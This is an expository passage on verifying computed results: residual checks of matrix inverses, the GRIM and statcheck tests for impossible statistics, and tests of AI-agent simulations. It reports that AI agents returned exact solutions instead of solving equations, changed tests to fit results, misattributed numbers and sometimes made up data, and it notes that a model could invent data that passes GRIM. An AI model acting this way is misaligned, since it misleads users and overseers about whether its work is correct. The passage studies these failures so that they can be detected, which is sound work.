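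The sampled inputs may also differ from users' inputs. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that a kernel can pass a test with random numbers and one matrix shape but still be wrong for extreme values or other shapes. A kernel can also give different results on different runs. Demmel and colleagues add that a program that passes on one input may still give a wrong result when it runs on that input again, because it may choose a different algorithm, either at random or because the available hardware has changed.

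Checking each output avoids these problems. A kernel that special-cases the test inputs gains no advantage, because every input is tested. Frequent failures only add the work of replacing rejected outputs. The guarantee covers only the property that the residual measures.

Turing's *Rounding-off Errors in Matrix Processes* (1948) makes much the same distinction between two kinds of error estimate. With some extra computation, a user can estimate how accurate a particular result is. Someone planning a calculation instead needs to estimate whether a method is likely to be accurate. Most of the paper is about planning, but it also includes a way to certify a finished result.

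### Turing's check of a computed inverse

Turing called a matrix B that someone claims is the inverse of A a "reputed inverse". Multiplying A by its true inverse gives I, so the residual is E = I − AB. Let M be the largest absolute value in a matrix. If n × M(E) is less than 1, no entry of B is wrong by more than

n × M(B) × M(E) / (1 − n × M(E)).

Suppose A has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and a program claims that its inverse is B, with the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2.01). The largest entry of the residual E is 0.01 in absolute value, so the bound is 2 × 2.01 × 0.01 / 0.98, or about 0.041. The true inverse has 2 in place of 2.01, so the actual error is 0.01. The bound uses B in place of the unknown inverse, so it needs no separate condition number.

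The check is independent, but computing E takes n³ multiplications, as many as computing the inverse by elimination. Turing noted that this adds no extra work if the user intends to improve the inverse anyway, since the improvement also needs E.

Turing thought it difficult to determine the accuracy of a solution to a set of equations without inverting the matrix. LAPACK can now estimate the accuracy with much less computation, though the result is less certain. According to a textbook passage that the mathematician Dopico quotes, Turing's paper also introduced the term "condition number".

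Fountoulakis and colleagues suggest a similar check for equations that uses an approximate inverse B as a certificate. The relative error of x̂ is at most the condition number of BA times ‖B(b − Ax̂)‖ / ‖Bb‖, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. For the nearly parallel lines and the answer (2, 0), the exact inverse turns the residual (0, 0.0001) into (−1, 1) and b into (1, 1). These have the same length and the condition number of BA is 1, so the bound is 100%, which equals the actual error. Adding (−1, 1) to the answer gives the correct solution, (1, 1).

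Bounding the condition number of BA may again require a full matrix product. But a user who solves many systems of equations with the same A has to do this only once, and each further solution takes about 3n² multiplications to check. The check gives a guarantee only if it also allows for its own rounding errors.

### The cost of checking every time

For a single set of n equations, computing the residual takes n² multiplications, and solving by elimination takes about n³/3. With 1,000 equations, the residual adds about 0.3% to the work.

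The competition's QR check takes much more arithmetic. Computing QᵀA and QᵀQ by the schoolbook method takes 2n³ multiplications, about three times the ⅔n³ needed for the usual QR factorisation, and the checker does it in 64-bit precision, which is slower. Multiplying by a random vector, as in Freivalds' check, reduces this to about 4.5n² multiplications, which is under 1% of the factorisation's count for n = 1,000 but about a fifth for n = 32. Looking for infinite or missing values takes no multiplications and would have caught the winner's failures on the smaller rank-deficient matrices.

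A user could run the fast kernel, check its output, and call the NVIDIA routine whenever the check fails. If the winning kernel failed as often as it did in the audit, running it would take about 1% of the baseline's time, and replacing the rejected outputs would take another 15%. Even if checking took no time, the combination would be only about six times faster than the baseline, compared with 107 times for the kernel alone. Many users have better-behaved matrices than those in the audit, so their gain would be larger. Replacements would barely slow the fourth-ranked kernel.

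### VERNA

Fountoulakis and colleagues propose a system called VERNA, the Verification Engine for Reliable Numerical Algorithms, to assess kernels whoever or whatever wrote them. It is to work in three steps:

1. Identify the operation, the algorithm and the arithmetic that the kernel uses.
2. Test the kernel against a specification of its error bounds and its treatment of exceptional values, with inputs on which unstable methods tend to fail.
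3. Issue a "certificate of trust" that records the checks, the inputs, the hardware and software, and the outcomes.

The team plans to get the error bounds from VSCL, its library of numerical analysis in Lean. AI agents wrote the library's roughly 1.7 million lines, and Lean checks the proofs. The team started the library because there was little to build on. It searched the roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and found only 13 about numerical methods.

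A proved bound covers every input that meets its assumptions, which no set of tests can do. If a kernel exceeds the bound on such an input, that is grounds for VERNA to reject it. Staying within the bound is not enough for acceptance, because worst-case bounds are often much larger than the errors of a good program.

VERNA is not yet a working system. The paper sets out its goal and leaves the design to a later publication, although the audit carried out a simple version of the testing step. VSCL's bounds assume that every operation has a small relative error and that no number becomes too large or too small to store. In the 64-bit format, the square of 10⁻²⁰⁰ rounds to zero, a relative error of 100%, so the bounds don't apply to calculations where this happens. Graphics processors add complications because manufacturers don't always publish the details of their arithmetic and compilers can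 reorder operations. Connecting the proofs to the compiled program is future work.

VERNA's certificate also differs from those that accompany a greatest common divisor or an optimal plan, because it documents how a kernel performed on selected inputs and doesn't prove that the next output is right. Fountoulakis and colleagues list certifying the particular answer returned as a separate goal.

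## Published statistics checked for impossible values

Checking a matrix program by its residuals requires both the input and the output. Many researchers don't share their data, so readers of a published study often have only outputs such as averages and test results. Readers can still prove some of those numbers wrong, because whole-number answers from a known number of people can produce only certain averages.

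### The GRIM test

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a way to check whether a reported mean of whole-number data is possible for the given sample size. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". In the paper's made-up example, 28 students each rate a belief with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the reported mean is 5.19. The true mean must be a whole number divided by 28. Since 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 rounds to 5.21, no set of 28 answers has a mean of 5.19.

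The test takes one multiplication, to find the nearest possible totals, and a division or two. Recomputing the mean would require the original answers.

Possible means for n people are 1/n apart. If n is below 100, this gap is larger than 0.01, so no two possible means round to the same two decimals, and only n of the 100 endings from .00 to .99 can occur. If a false mean is equally likely to have any ending, the test catches it with probability 1 − n/100, apart from small differences due to rounding exact halves. This probability is 72% for 28 people, 25% for 75, and zero for 100 or more. If a paper contains several false means, the test is more likely to catch at least one. With 75 people, six false means would all pass with probability 0.75⁶, or about 18%.

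The test works for larger groups when the statistic is reported to more decimal places. A percentage with one decimal is a fraction with three, so it can be tested for groups of up to about 1,000. The test can therefore check a model's reported accuracy on a small benchmark. For example, no model can score 87.5% on 150 questions marked right or wrong, because 131 correct answers give 87.3% and 132 give 88.0%.

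Some errors always pass this check. If a researcher types one student's 5 as a 6, the total for the 28 students rises by one, and the wrong mean is still a whole number divided by 28.

An extension called GRIMMER applies similar reasoning to standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers are spread. Suppose ten whole-number answers have a mean of 3.40 and a reported standard deviation of 1.20. The answers add up to 34, and the usual formula puts the sum of their squares between 128.45 and 128.67. That sum must be a whole number, and none lies in that range, so the standard deviation is impossible. *Statistical heartburn* used both tests on four papers about diners at a pizza buffet, where almost all the means and standard deviations came from groups of fewer than 100 people.

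### Errors in psychology papers

Brown and Heathers looked at 260 articles published in three leading psychology journals between 2011 and 2015. Only 71 had data they could test. Of these, 36 contained at least one apparently impossible value, and 16 had problems that Brown and Heathers considered substantial.

They asked for the data behind the 21 more serious cases and received data or an explanation for nine. All nine had reporting errors, though one of the apparent inconsistencies was the authors' own misreading of a scale. Many of the errors came from wrong sample sizes, often because some people had not answered every question. In one paper, a spreadsheet formula had selected the wrong cells. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, also attributes most impossible means to carelessness and only rarely to dishonesty.

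An impossible mean may also have little effect on the conclusion. *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models*, a 2026 review of animal studies, found potential inconsistencies in seven of the 11 studies it could test, but excluding all seven hardly changed the combined results.

### When a possible mean fails

GRIM can prove that a reported mean is impossible, but unlike a certificate check, it cannot prove that an answer is right. Even a rejection is proof only if the tester has the right sample size, scale and rounding rule. The mean of 5.19 becomes possible if one of the 28 students skipped the question, since 140/27 rounds to 5.19, or if each student's score is the average of three questions, since 436/84 does too.

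*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute of the second kind. A critic had tested the mean attractiveness ratings in a study of sexual scents as if each person had given one whole-number rating. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings. Correcting for this made some of the "impossible" means possible.

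The test result can also depend on the rounding rule. The same commentary treats means of 5.67 and 5.77 from 40 people as borderline failures, because 227/40 = 5.675 and 231/40 = 5.775 should round up to 5.68 and 5.78. Brown and Heathers allow exact halves to round either way, so their version of the test would accept both reported means.

### statcheck

Many studies also report a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05. The p-value follows from the *test statistic*, such as t or F, and the *degrees of freedom*, which depend on the sample size. The program statcheck extracts these values from an article, recomputes the p-value, and flags any mismatch. If a paper reports F(1, 23) = 4.5, p = .23, the recomputed p-value is .045. This is a *gross* inconsistency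 because the recomputed value changes the result from non-significant to significant.

Statcheck allows for rounding when it compares reported and recomputed p-values. For example, it accepts a report of t(28) = 2.0, p < .05, even though a t of exactly 2.0 gives p = .055. The reported 2.0 could be rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05, and 2.05 gives p = .0498.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran the program on 30,717 articles from eight journals and found 258,105 p-values in 16,695 of them. About 9.7% of the p-values were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent. Of the articles with p-values, 49.6% had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had at least one gross inconsistency. A smaller survey, *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy*, found at least one inconsistency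 in 67 of 173 articles (38.7%).

GRIM and statcheck test different relationships between reported numbers. The pig study also reports t(53) = 3.56, p < .001, which statcheck would accept. That t value also matches the two groups' reported means and standard deviations, even though the means are impossible. A typo in one mean would normally create a mismatch, so Brown and Heathers consider impossible means with a matching t value more suspicious than an impossible mean alone.

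### The dispute over false alarms

In 2016 a researcher posted statcheck reports on many articles to PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. The German Psychological Society (DGP, 2016) objected that authors should have a chance to respond before anyone publicly flags their work, and that false alarms should be removed at once. The researcher acknowledged in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016) that the program makes mistakes, and began rescanning the articles with a newer version.

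*Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (Schmidt, 2016) makes the main technical criticism, which is that statcheck doesn't recognise p-values corrected for multiple tests. Researchers who run several tests often raise their p-values to allow for the extra chances of a fluke. Suppose a paper reports t(28) = 2.14 as one of three tests. The uncorrected p-value is .04, and the common Bonferroni correction triples it to .12. Statcheck flags .12 as a gross inconsistency, but accepts .04 even if the paper should have corrected it. In one report on Schmidt's own work, 14 of 18 flags were false alarms, and in another, 16 of 17 were.

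Nuijten and colleagues had thought statistical corrections such as Bonferroni's were too rare to matter, because only 96 of their 30,717 articles contained the word "Bonferroni". In *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), they conceded that corrections were more common than they had estimated, but argued that these did not explain the high error rates. They reported that statcheck caught 85.3% to 100% of inconsistencies and accepted 96% to 100% of consistent results, depending on the settings and assumptions. Schmidt recalculated the figures and found that statcheck caught only 52% of errors and that 60.4% of its flags were correct.

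The two sides' figures for false alarms can both be correct. If 50 of 1,000 results are inconsistent, a program that flags all 50 and accepts 96% of the others raises 38 false alarms, so only 57% of its flags are right. That error rate may be tolerable for authors checking a draft, but it's a poor basis for public accusations.

In the original validation sample, statcheck flagged 56 of 775 results (7.2%), while people checking by hand had found errors in 4.3% of a larger set of results from the same articles. Eleven of the flags were for corrected p-values, and another eleven were for values written as p = .000, which the human checkers had accepted although a p-value can't be exactly zero. Without these 22 flags, statcheck's rate falls to 4.4%, so they account for nearly all of the difference in this sample.

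### Getting the numbers out of a paper

statcheck can only test results that it can read. In the same validation study it read 67.5% of the results that people had extracted by hand, and it mostly missed results in tables or with an extra number before the p-value. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tried 187 short test strings and found that replacing a comma with a semicolon was enough to hide a result. The program also mistook many unfamiliar statistics for chi-square, a common test statistic, and so computed the wrong p-value.

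Language models can handle more varied wording. Pleunes (2025) studied AI extraction as a way to improve statcheck and GRIM in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*. The Black Spatula Project instead investigates how well models can themselves find errors in papers. It began after a simple arithmetic mistake in a study led many people to throw out their black plastic kitchen utensils.

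Extraction can introduce errors. In *Kurate*, Vowels and Cummins (2026) compared a model-based system with expert labels on published trial results. It matched the experts on 21 of 22 p-values, but on only 35 of 46 summary statistics, 38 of 46 participant counts and 10 of 16 percentages. Many of the passages contained several numbers, so some mismatches may reflect ambiguous labels. GRIM needs both a mean and a sample size, and a system with these error rates would get both right only about 63% of the time if the errors were independent. With groups of 28, most of the misread pairs would fail the test, so around a quarter of all correctly reported means could produce false alarms. Someone therefore has to compare each rejected value with the original text. Kurate makes this easier by linking its judgments to their source passages.

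### Consistent numbers from invented data or the wrong test

Anyone who invents 28 whole-number answers and computes the statistics from them will pass both GRIM and statcheck. A language model that can run code could do this in seconds. The tests are more likely to catch someone who makes up the mean directly.

These checks also miss specification errors, in which the calculation is correct but the statistical model is wrong. Suppose a trial assigns 20 whole schools to one of two teaching methods, and the analysis treats their 500 pupils as independent. The reported result is t(498) = 2.50, p = .01, and the p-value matches the test statistic and degrees of freedom. But pupils in the same school tend to resemble one another, so the evidence may be much weaker than the p-value suggests. A reader can detect this error only from the study's design.

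Researchers have therefore looked for other signs that results were invented. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) compared tables from 1,173 papers that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 wrote with invented results against tables from 1,215 human-written papers. Rows in the human-written tables more often contained numbers related by simple differences or percentage changes, as expected when a table reports improvements over a baseline. The invented tables had conventional headings, but their digits were unusually hard for a language model to predict compared with the headings.

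A classifier based on such features gave a randomly chosen GPT-4o paper a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen human-written one 98.7% of the time. The rate fell to 88.3% for papers by GPT-5.2, which the classifier had not been trained on. Such a score can help an editor decide which papers to examine, but unlike a failed GRIM test, it doesn't identify a number that must be wrong.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

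Papers by AI agents that run real experiments have a different problem, which is mislabelled numbers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from a benchmark in which nine agents wrote follow-ups to fifteen scientific papers. Annotators checked 211 reported results from a sample of these papers against the agents' files and found 53 without proper support. Six of the 53 were missing from the files, and the other 47 were there but belonged to something else. One agent reported a "CNOT overhead multiplier" (a cost measure in quantum computing) of 1.57, but the only match in its files was the time a step had taken, 1.57 seconds. Others reported a standard deviation as a mean, or a single run as an average of three.

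GRIM and statcheck don't test for misplaced numbers, because a misplaced number can still be a possible value. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study, a simple search of the files for each number accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported results. Their checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the file. It then repeats the search with up to ten slightly different false values, and accepts the paper's number only if it matches better than all of them.

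The checker accepted 85 results, of which 78 were properly supported. But it accepted only about a third of all supported results, so a rejection is weak evidence of an error. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted 95% of the supported results, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. Of the 129 results not used for tuning, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were supported.

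The checker needs the agent's files, which readers of ordinary papers rarely have. It also does not verify that the values in those files are real, so an agent that wrote invented values to a clearly labelled results file could pass.

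## A scientific simulation run by an AI agent

A simulation can produce millions of numbers, and its user rarely has correct results to compare them with. But the physics usually implies relations that a correct result must satisfy, and many of these are easy to test.

In this example, a user asks an agent for the temperatures at time 0.1 along a rod of length 1 with insulated ends. The temperature u at position x and time t obeys the heat equation, ∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x², with diffusion coefficient D = 1. The initial temperature is 1 + cos(πx), which falls from 2 at the left end to 0 at the right. The agent writes a program that divides the rod into cells of width h and advances in short time steps Δt. In each step, the heat that flows between two neighbouring cells is DΔt/h² times their temperature difference. The agent mistakenly sets D to 1.1.

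### Units

Both sides of the heat equation must be in degrees per unit of time, so D must be in units of length squared per unit of time. An agent that uses the material's conductivity for D, without dividing by density and heat capacity, fails this check. A reviewer can do the check by reading the formulas, without running a simulation.

A units check can't catch 1.1 in place of 1, because both have the same units. It also has to be applied to the formulas, not just the numbers they produce. If the program omits a division by the length squared, the results don't change for a rod of length 1, but they are wrong for any other length.

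*spectroxide* (2026) describes a cosmology code written with Claude. After its developers began requiring Claude to check the units of every rate coefficient, physics bugs became noticeably rarer and less severe. They had no comparison group, so bugs might have become rarer anyway as the code matured.

### Conservation of heat

No heat can leave an insulated rod, so the total of its cell temperatures must stay constant. For example, suppose four cells start at 4, 2, 1 and 1, with DΔt/h² = 0.25. After one step they are at 3.5, 2.25, 1.25 and 1, and the total is still 8. With the wrong coefficient, the factor is 0.275 and the cells end at 3.45, 2.275, 1.275 and 1. The total is again 8, so checking it does not reveal the error.

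The program adds to one cell exactly what it subtracts from the next, so it conserves heat for any value of D, apart from rounding. Checking the total heat takes one addition per cell and catches leaks, but it can't detect a wrong D. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) reports the kind of failure this check does catch. A simulation written with a language model showed a false depletion because its transport method was not conservative.

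### Limiting cases and exact solutions

After a long time, the rod should settle at its average temperature of 1 everywhere. A program with D = 1.1 also reaches this state, only sooner, so checking this *limiting case* doesn't reveal the wrong D. But it catches an error that the conservation check misses. Suppose the program holds the ends at their starting temperatures of 2 and 0 instead of insulating them. Heat then enters the hot end as fast as it leaves the cold end, so the total heat stays constant, but the temperatures settle on a straight line from 2 to 0.

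To catch the wrong coefficient, the checker needs a quantity that depends on D. The exact solution here is 1 + e^(−π²Dt) cos(πx). At time 0.1, the amplitude of the cosine term should be 0.373 of its starting value with the correct D = 1, but it is 0.338 with D = 1.1. The checker can solve for D from 0.338 and recover 1.10, the coefficient the program used.

The same test works for other starting temperatures, because each is an average plus a sum of cosine waves, or *modes*. The wave cos(πx) decays most slowly. To measure it, the checker multiplies each cell's temperature by cos(πx) and adds the results, then does the same for the starting temperatures and compares the two sums. This takes two multiplications per cell, while the simulation updates every cell thousands of times on a fine grid.

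Most simulations have irregular shapes or varying materials, so no such formula exists for them. A checker can still compute a residual, as with the matrix software. In all these tests, the checker must take D from the user's request, not from the program.

### Refining the grid

The program's method is second-order, so halving the cell width should divide the error by about four. The table shows the size of the slowest mode at time 0.1, computed with time steps short enough to add no visible error. The exact value is 0.3727.

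| Cells | Result with D = 1 | Error | Result with D = 1.1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3757 | 0.0030 | 0.3407 | −0.0320 |
| 20 | 0.3735 | 0.0008 | 0.3384 | −0.0343 |
| 40 | 0.3729 | 0.0002 | 0.3379 | −0.0348 |

Comparison with the exact value makes the wrong coefficient obvious, because the error settles near 0.035 instead of shrinking as the grid gets finer. Without the exact value, the checker can only compare each grid's result with the next, and both programs look equally good because their results change by 0.0023 and then by 0.0006. Refining the grid without a known answer shows that a program is converging on the solution of some equation, which may not be the right one.

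Refining the grid exposes faults in the numerical method. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) introduces such a fault by replacing a second-order formula with a first-order one. Halving the cell width then only halves the error, whereas the second-order formula would reduce it to about a quarter.

Halving the cell width doubles the number of cells, and this method then needs four times as many steps to remain stable, so the run takes eight times the computation. Repeating the simulation on coarser grids takes less. Two coarser runs, each doubling the cell width, add 1/8 + 1/64, or about 14%, to the original computation. In three dimensions they add about 3%.

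### Changing the input

A *metamorphic relation* links a change in the input to a known change in the output. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) explains that tests of these relations are meant for programs where nobody can supply the correct output for each input. For the rod, adding 10 degrees to every starting temperature should add 10 degrees to every result, and reversing the starting temperatures from left to right should reverse the results. A program with D = 1.1 passes both tests.

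Another relation is that doubling D and halving the time should leave the result unchanged. Whether this test exposes the error depends on how the agent made it. If the agent wrote 1.1 into the code and the program ignores the coefficient it receives, the slowest mode is 0.581 in the second run instead of 0.338, so the test fails. If the program multiplies every coefficient by 1.1, perhaps through a bad unit conversion, both runs give 0.338 and the test passes.

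A metamorphic test needs at least one more run, so it is cheap only if a coarse grid or a short simulation is enough.

### Manufactured solutions

When an equation has no known solution, a tester can choose a solution first and then work out which problem it solves. For the rod, the tester might choose e^(−t) cos(πx). Substituting this into the heat equation with D = 1 leaves a mismatch of (π² − 1)e^(−t) cos(πx), so the tester adds a heat source equal to it. Given this source and the matching starting temperatures, the program should return the chosen solution, with an error that shrinks as expected when the grid is refined. This *method of manufactured solutions* works for very complicated equations, because differentiating a formula is much easier than solving an equation.

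A program with D = 1.1 soon settles at about 90% of the chosen solution and fails. But if the agent also uses 1.1 to work out the source, the two errors cancel and the program passes, so the tester has to derive the source independently. Even with a correct program, the agent may still enter the wrong length or starting temperature in the user's run, which this method doesn't test.

*GAV* (2026) uses manufactured solutions to give agents an unlimited supply of practice problems with known answers. But the source and the starting temperatures reveal the solution, so an agent can work out the formula and return its values without solving the problem numerically.

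In *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, Linghu and Wang (2026) measured how often an agent returns the exact solution instead of solving the equation numerically. A Codex agent running GPT-5.2 attempted 290 tasks five times each, and 1,162 of the 1,450 runs passed. In 120 of the passing runs the program only evaluated the exact solution, and in another five it ran a solver but still returned the exact solution. All 125 had relative errors below 10⁻¹⁴, far smaller than any numerical method produced on these tasks. When the prompt forbade the shortcut, 107 of the 125 runs passed by solving the equation, so in most cases the agent could have passed without the shortcut.

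Some programs were too tangled to judge by reading. Two expert reviewers agreed that 42 of 90 such programs had not really solved the equation. Linghu and Wang reran all 90 on changed data, a metamorphic test. None returned a field derived from the known answer, but 28 worked only on problems that shared some structure with the original.

Some changes to a task catch faulty programs that other changes miss. Linghu and Wang also built decoy programs, including one kind that combined stored solutions. Decoys of this kind passed every time Linghu and Wang scaled the source, shifted the boundary values or refined the grid, but failed every time they changed something structural, such as a coefficient or the position of a corner. All 34 agent-written programs that passed their original task in this experiment also passed every variant.

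The reference can be wrong too. Ten of the benchmark's tasks stated the source with the wrong sign. In a later experiment, the checker rejected two programs that correctly solved one of these tasks as stated.

### A Monte Carlo estimate

Many simulations use the *Monte Carlo* method, which estimates a quantity by averaging random samples. For example, one can estimate the rod's temperature at a point by following many random paths from it and averaging the initial temperatures at the points where they end. Two correct runs give slightly different averages, so there is no single right output to check against. A checker could draw its own smaller sample, but the typical error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. With 1% of the samples, the checker's typical error is ten times the original run's, so it can't reliably detect smaller mistakes.

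*Trustworthy Monte Carlo* (Harviainen, Kaski and Koivisto, 2022) shows how to attach a proof to some Monte Carlo estimates, for example when the solver has to average a million samples.

1. The checker supplies the random bits, so the average now has one correct value. To avoid generating millions of bits, it draws a short seed and combines the bits of every non-empty subset, recording 1 if the subset contains an odd number of ones. Twenty random bits give 1,048,575 in this way. Any two of them are independent, which is enough to keep the average as accurate as usual in the sense of its variance. If each sample needs several random bits, the checker draws several seeds.
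2. The solver divides the samples into 1,000 batches of 1,000. The rules of the calculation define a polynomial whose value at point k is the total of batch k. The solver sends its values at enough points to determine the whole polynomial.
3. The checker reconstructs the polynomial and picks a random point. It calculates the true polynomial's value there for itself, which takes about as much work as one batch. If the two values agree, it accepts the batch totals and adds them up.

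Recomputing one random batch would take similar work, but if only one total were wrong, it would catch the error just once in 1,000 tries. In the polynomial check, one wrong total changes the polynomial's value at almost every point. By the same argument as for sum-check, with degree 10,000 and a prime near 10¹², a wrong proof passes at most once in 100 million tries.

The checker's work is roughly the square root of the total. A calculation of 10¹² operations would take about a million operations to check, leaving out smaller factors. The solver may have to do much more work, because it has to express each sample in additions and multiplications, and its work grows with the degree of the resulting polynomial. Even testing whether one number is smaller than another requires handling their individual bits, which raises the degree. In one of the paper's examples, estimating how many solutions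 a logical formula has, the overhead grows as the number of clauses times the square of the number of variables.

Harviainen and colleagues present a theory with a small demonstration program and give no running times. They leave open whether the method extends to Markov chain Monte Carlo, a widely used variant in which each sample depends on the one before. The proof covers only the arithmetic, so an average of too few samples, or of paths that spread with D = 1.1, can still have a valid proof.

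### Simulations that run and are wrong

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' mistakes by their effects. If a user asks for time steps of 2 femtoseconds in a simulation of moving atoms and the agent uses 1 femtosecond, the simulation only takes longer than necessary, which is a *benign* error. Steps of 10 femtoseconds make it crash, which is a *loud* error. Steps of 3 femtoseconds let it finish with plausible but corrupted results, which is a *silent* error.

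Silent errors are common. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, asked three models to write input files for the simulator MOOSE in 220 cases. When the models could use only the simulator's error messages to repair their files, 39% to 40% of all cases ran but encoded the wrong physics. They then gave the models feedback from a program that reads the equations back out of the input file and compares them with the model's own summary of what the user wanted. The share that ran with the wrong physics fell to between 28% and 31%, and the share that ran with the right physics rose from 35–43% to 57–60%. A case counted as having run if the simulator started, even if it didn't reach a solution. The comparison also lets coefficients differ by up to 10%, for example 1.1 in place of 1.

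Newer models also submit wrong programs after testing them. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 17 tasks in structural mechanics. The agents could run and revise their code, but 249 of the 926 programs they submitted (27%) were wrong.

Some silent errors come from a wrong measurement rather than from the simulation. *MDGYM* (2026), a benchmark of molecular simulations, notes that agents may extract the wrong quantity or average over the wrong time window. In *PRBench* (2026), agents reproducing physics papers almost never traced a strange output back to its cause. One agent's scripts ran without error but produced no output. In such cases, agents typically accepted the result or, at worst, made up data.

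The clearest real counterpart to the wrong coefficient is in *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026), which describes an agent system for simulating underground carbon dioxide storage. A user requested injection at 2 kilograms per second for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring until day 3,650. The generated input files used 10 or 5 kilograms per second and didn't stop the injection on time. The mass balance check passed because the stored gas matched the gas injected. Injecting 10 kilograms per second until the last day would give 12.5 times the requested total.

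The paper adds a check that compares the injection rate and dates in the input file with the request. This check involves only a few numbers, and a similar one would catch D = 1.1 before the simulation starts.

### What the checks caught

Checks tend to catch the faults that their designers plant. Taverniers and colleagues fed 15 violations directly to their physical checks, which caught all of them and raised no false alarms on correct values. They then put seven defects into actual input files and switched off the checks on inputs. Five of the runs crashed or failed a physical check, but two passed. In one, the rock had a negative density. In the other, the layer meant to seal in the gas was as permeable as the storage layer, which is possible for rock but wrong for a seal.

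In *Rules to Tools*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap. They prepared 14 checks for seven scientific programming tasks, based on the equations and other requirements in the task descriptions. The checks accepted correct programs in all 36 trials and caught all seven planted faults, but flagged only one of seven programs that a model had got wrong by itself. People usually plant faults they already know how to detect, so coverage measured on planted faults can be far too optimistic.

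Ready-made checks may still help a little with repairs. Across two sets of tasks, agents with written descriptions of the checks fixed the programs in 26 of 30 attempts, and agents that could also call the ready-made checks fixed them in 29. That difference could be due to chance.

Hamdi and colleagues had language models classify what went wrong with the agents' own tests in the 249 failed submissions. A submission could fall into several categories.

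| Weakness in the agent's tests | Share of wrong submissions |
|---|---|
| Left out relevant cases | 73.1% |
| Relied on generic consistency checks | 70.3% |
| Shared an error with the program | 28.5% |
| Changed the test to fit the result | 12.0% |
| Changed the program after testing it | 6.0% |
| Used tests too lenient to catch errors | 4.4% |

These figures show that many wrong programs pass generic checks, but not how often such checks work, because the study left out successful submissions. One agent confirmed that its matrix was symmetric and that moving the whole object caused no strain, but its program failed on a distorted grid. Another set a tolerance larger than the expected movement, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. Similarly, 375 tests of *spectroxide* took their expected values from the code's own output and so missed a systematic error in it. In *OSWorld-Science*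 (2026), agents using scientific software declared some tasks finished after checking only row counts and file shapes, which a wrong setting doesn't change.

Having a second model test the program seems to help. Hamdi and colleagues had one model write the program and another test it from the task description, without access to the source code. With GPT-6 Astra writing and Claude Fable 5.1 testing, 79 of 85 runs were correct, compared with 70 for Astra and 74 for Fable when each wrote the program in one attempt without running it. The researchers didn't test either model alone with the same tools, so some of the gain may come from being able to run and revise code.

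In one run with the roles reversed, Fable's first program matched an exact solution to within about 10⁻¹¹. Astra then tried other loads and grids and found further errors. One of its checks was a metamorphic test that moved the whole boundary by the same amount, which should move the interior equally. The interior didn't move as expected, and Fable traced the fault to a wrong derivative. The comparison with the exact solution had missed this error because it covered only a uniform deformation.

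*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) reports the largest gain. The system tests whether a problem has a stable, unique solution, whether the method converges, and how large the error can be. Yang reports that these checks cut silent failures from 42% to 1.5% across 134 cases, but also gives 42% as the failure rate on the 12 problems used to design the checks. The results on 72 tasks from outside scientists are more informative, with the success rate rising from 53% to 89%.

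### Data analysis without a governing law

An agent that explores a data set usually has no equation to check its answer against. If it mistakenly includes practice trials in an average reaction time, the average violates no conservation law and would also pass the tests for impossible published statistics.

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 1,054 data-analysis tasks, on which an existing agent that repeatedly verifies its own plans produced 405 silent errors. The paper's system, RADAR, records each operation and checks it against what the agent has already found in the data. For example, if a complete list of a column's values contains "USA" but not "United States", RADAR rejects a filter for "United States". It also stops an agent from joining two five-row rankings without specifying how the rows correspond, which would produce 25 rows.

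RADAR made 289 silent errors on the same tasks, but it reduced some kinds of error much more than others. Errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%. Errors in choosing the scope or selecting the data, the most common kind, fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A program can detect that a join has multiplied the rows, but whether to include a particular year or group depends on what the user meant.

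*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) found similar problems when agents reused data from neuroscience experiments. The agents usually failed because they filtered trials or neurons inconsistently, processed the data wrongly, or made unchecked assumptions about its meaning; crashes were rarely the cause. Most errors varied from one run to the next, so comparing several runs could expose many of them, though this requires repeating the computation. The paper suggests that data owners publish expected statistics for their data sets, which a checker could compare with the agent's results. For instance, a published number of valid trials would reveal that an agent had kept the practice trials.

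For a replication, the published results provide such targets. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) had agents reproduce social-science findings without the original code, and measured the difference between each coefficient and the published one in units of its standard error. Agents reproduced descriptive statistics more easily than the main results. A close match is good evidence that the agent chose the same data and method as the original researchers, but a mismatch may mean that the agent is wrong, the paper is wrong, or the paper leaves out a step.

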